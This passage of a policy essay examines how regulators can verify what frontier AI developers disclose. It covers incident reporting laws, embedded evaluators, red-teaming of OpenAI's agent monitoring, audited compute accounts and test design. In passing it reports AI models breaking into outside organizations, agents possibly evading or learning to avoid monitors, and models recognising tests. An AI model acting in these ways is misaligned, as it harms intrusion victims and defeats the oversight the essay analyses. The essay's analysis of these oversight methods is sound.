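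The duty to report incidents has already failed in one important case. At a state hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether any of the three state laws required the attack to be reported. California learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it publicly.

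Officials might have heard about the intrusion sooner from its victim, Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. A law that also encouraged victims to report would give officials a source that doesn't depend on the developer, although two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

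Published safety frameworks are easier to check, because anyone can compare a company's promises with what it does. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore violated SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Members of the public can't take such an accusation to court, because only California's attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025).

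Reporting requirements also depend on officials knowing which companies must report. A duty to register avoids the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, because the company must come forward based on facts it already knows, such as its revenue and the size of its training runs. Officials don't need to know anything about its models beforehand. If the company doesn't register, it has already broken the law. A tip from a former employee or news of a huge order for chips could be enough to start an inquiry, because the agency would only have to show that the company met the definition and hadn't registered.

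New York's registration duty covers only large developers, and it produces a list of companies. A register of models would tell officials more.

Officials who receive the same kind of report from every developer can also check what companies say about each other. If one developer claims that a competitor has overtaken it, officials can read the competitor's own filing, though this won't help much when the competitor is in China.

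### Comparing what a firm tells different audiences

The new state laws will produce many documents that others can compare with a company's public claims. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), three partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies that if their regulatory records differ from their other statements, they may face a case under the AI law and another under securities, fraud or consumer protection law at the same time.

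Suppose a listed developer called Brightmoor tells investors in May that its new model, which it hopes to sell to security departments, can find and exploit weaknesses in a company's network without human help. The same month, its confidential summary to California rates the model's ability to carry out a cyberattack as low. Brightmoor may have tested an earlier version, or the teams that wrote the two statements may never have spoken. But if both statements describe the same model, at least one is probably misleading, and an official can question the firm without needing a leak or an informant.

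The Cooley lawyers' main example is an October 2023 accident in which a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. State and federal rules required the company to describe what had really happened, but the full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims go ahead. The judge compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the differences large enough to support allegations that the statements were false and were more than an honest mistake.

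This shows that courts will make such comparisons, but the people misled were the public and investors. Nobody has yet used the method to show that an AI developer understated its model's capabilities to a regulator. Investors have little reason to try, because they lose money when a company exaggerates to them, not when it misleads the state by playing down a danger. Officials are also better placed to make the comparison, since they have the confidential filing and can read the investor statements for free.

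The judge in the Cruise case also distinguished between two ways of describing the car. Cruise had called it "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. It had also claimed "Level 4" autonomy, which an industry standard defines precisely, so the judge could test the claim. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public, much as Google advised its staff about the word "market". This is sound legal advice, but it leaves officials with fewer precise public statements to compare with what a company tells them.

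They also want companies to record the factual basis for every claim about AI before making it. This record would give investigators good evidence of what the company knew.

The method fails where a company has nothing to tell investors. Brightmoor's filing on biological weapons, for example, would have no counterpart.

### Testers inside the company

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, worked inside OpenAI to stress-test the system that watches the company's own AI agents for misbehavior. They report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) that OpenAI let them see its internal code, the instructions and settings of its monitors, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work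 the system covered, and whether an agent could switch it off or get around it.

METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI had also not been monitoring its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI later told METR that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but METR has not checked this. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. The testers examined the system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings don't describe how well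 it works today.

A company can report only the incidents it notices, so it may understate the total even when it reports honestly. Suppose its monitors cover 80 percent of its agents' work and record eight serious incidents. If the other 20 percent is similar, there were about ten in total. There may have been more, especially if the agents learn which work is unmonitored. An official needs to know the coverage to interpret the count, and only someone with deep access can estimate it.

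Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. So inside access can also support a company's account.

Both visits lasted three weeks and depended on an invitation. In September, Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which companies take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In his November essay, he made this one of five principles for federal legislation. He also pointed out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry.

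An embedded evaluator could in principle catch almost anything a firm understates. The evaluator could attend the meeting where a team drops a weapons test and ask why, and could read the test logs rather than rely on the summary.

One objection is that a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and that question remains if a company selects its evaluators and can dismiss them. The evaluators may also have signed agreements that bar them from telling officials what they find. Even evaluators who are free to report may come to see things as the company's engineers do after working beside them for a year.

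People who can do the work are also in short supply, and the developers want to hire them. By the time the Carnegie guide came out, for example, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had gone to the California office that receives the developers' reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

California may make such oversight compulsory. In November, a state report prepared with expert advice recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and emergency power to order a model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Assure Act, a bill reported on December 7, would require the largest companies to accept outside auditors and would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill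 would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

### Audited compute accounts

A developer needs chips to run a model, even one it keeps secret. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. The accounts are meant to verify that a company that promises to slow down does so, but they would also expose some kinds of understatement.

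The accounts would work in four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person or program that started it, the type of chip and the hours used. The log also names the model whenever the job involves running one.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
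3. It publishes the totals, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

In the proposal's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Another 2 percent serves customers but also produces data for training new models, so Dean and Larsen count it toward capabilities, bringing the capabilities total to 66 percent.

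An auditor with the log would see any model that staff were using, including one the company had never announced. The log would also show whether the company had run its safety tests, but not the scores. It would show roughly how much computing the company had used for the tests, which is some evidence of how hard it tried to bring out the model's full capabilities.

Descriptions of 30 randomly chosen projects would probably reveal large-scale mislabeling but could easily miss small amounts. The company picks projects with probability proportional to the computing they use. If a tenth of the computing in this group were really capabilities research, the chance that the 30 projects included at least one such case would be about 96 percent (1 − 0.9^30). If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Both figures assume that the choice is truly random and the descriptions are honest.

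Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under serious pressure to cheat. The estimate is based on reasoning about a proposed system, not on a trial, and it depends on companies adopting those measures. Even with better reporting, they worry about executives who lie and about conspiracies that executives don't know of. They also expect companies to find loopholes without openly lying, such as using computing outside the company or stretching the definition of harmless research.

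The proposal considers capping capabilities research at 15 percent, so an error of 6 percent may matter a good deal. If the error is six percentage points of all computing, a company that reported exactly 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, 40 percent more than the cap allows. A check with that error would still expose a company using 60 percent. In a post with the same title as the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

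### Staff who speak up

Employees can reveal things that reporting forms don't cover, such as why the company dropped a test. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making rules that stop certain employees from disclosing a danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law. According to ZwillGen, these employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, and may report it openly or anonymously. If such a rule had existed in 2024, it might have helped some of the people who signed "A Right to Warn".

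The protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An employee in Brightmoor's investor relations department who noticed that the May presentation contradicted the state filing would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but can win only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). Those remedies are less than someone would want after giving up a highly paid job and valuable shares to report a danger.

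There are no official figures yet on how often employees have used the protections, but the attorney general must publish anonymized figures every year starting in January 2027. Meanwhile, some insiders have talked to journalists, as they did to Axios about unreleased models. Officials can learn from such reports that something exists, but anonymous remarks are hard to follow up.

A Connecticut law requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of staff reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could later use these summaries to argue that a company knew its public account was false. The summaries would also make it hard for executives to tell a regulator that the warnings never reached them.

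### Tests that keep bad systems out

A regulator may not need to find out what a company knows if companies with bad systems choose to stay out of the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out when a test can lead those companies to stay out without driving away companies that comply.

Suppose a company pays $10 million to enter a market and earns $15 million there if its system passes a test on randomly chosen questions, but nothing if it fails. A system that meets the rules passes 90 percent of the time, so its maker can expect to earn $13.5 million and enters. A system that breaks the rules passes by luck 20 percent of the time, so its maker can expect to earn only $3 million and stays out of the market without having told the regulator anything.

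Singh and colleagues proved that a scheme like this can perfectly separate systems that follow the rules from systems that break them only if every random mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rules. Checklists often fail this condition. For example, a law might allow dangerous answers to at most 5 percent of biology questions and at most 5 percent of hacking questions. If one model gives dangerous answers to 9 percent of the biology questions and none of the hacking questions, and a second model does the reverse, both fail. But a company could pass without improving either model by sending each question to one of the two at random, which would result in dangerous answers to 4.5 percent of each kind of question.

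A single limit on the sum of the two rates would close this loophole, because a mixture of two models that each exceed the limit would also exceed it. But a company could then make up for poor results in biology with good ones in hacking. The scheme also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it does for customers, and models are getting better at recognizing tests. Nor can the scheme deter a developer that keeps its model for itself.

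### What checking costs

Each additional person who sees a developer's secrets might leak them. METR's work at Anthropic produced records of covert attacks and ideas for new ones, which would help anyone trying to defeat the same defenses. This is a good reason to publish such findings only in outline. California's yearly incident reports will also have to omit trade secrets and anything that would endanger a developer's cybersecurity, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The public and the legislature will therefore know less than the office that writes the reports and will have to trust its judgment about what to leave out.

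Checking also costs money, which is hardest on small firms. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. That spares start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. A test based on spending on computing would include that laboratory and still exempt most small firms, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

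A badly designed check gives a firm a reason to know less, by skipping tests or leaving logs unread. An auditor who only compares reports with records won't notice, because the two will match.

Dean and Larsen expect their accounts to have the opposite effect. They argue that if executives face real penalties for publishing false figures, the chief executive and the board will investigate their own company to make sure the figures are right. A developer that must publish a figure every two weeks has to look in order to produce it, whereas one that must report whatever it finds can avoid reporting by not looking. California could apply this to incidents by requiring developers to state each quarter what share of their agents' activity they had monitored and how many incidents they had found in it.
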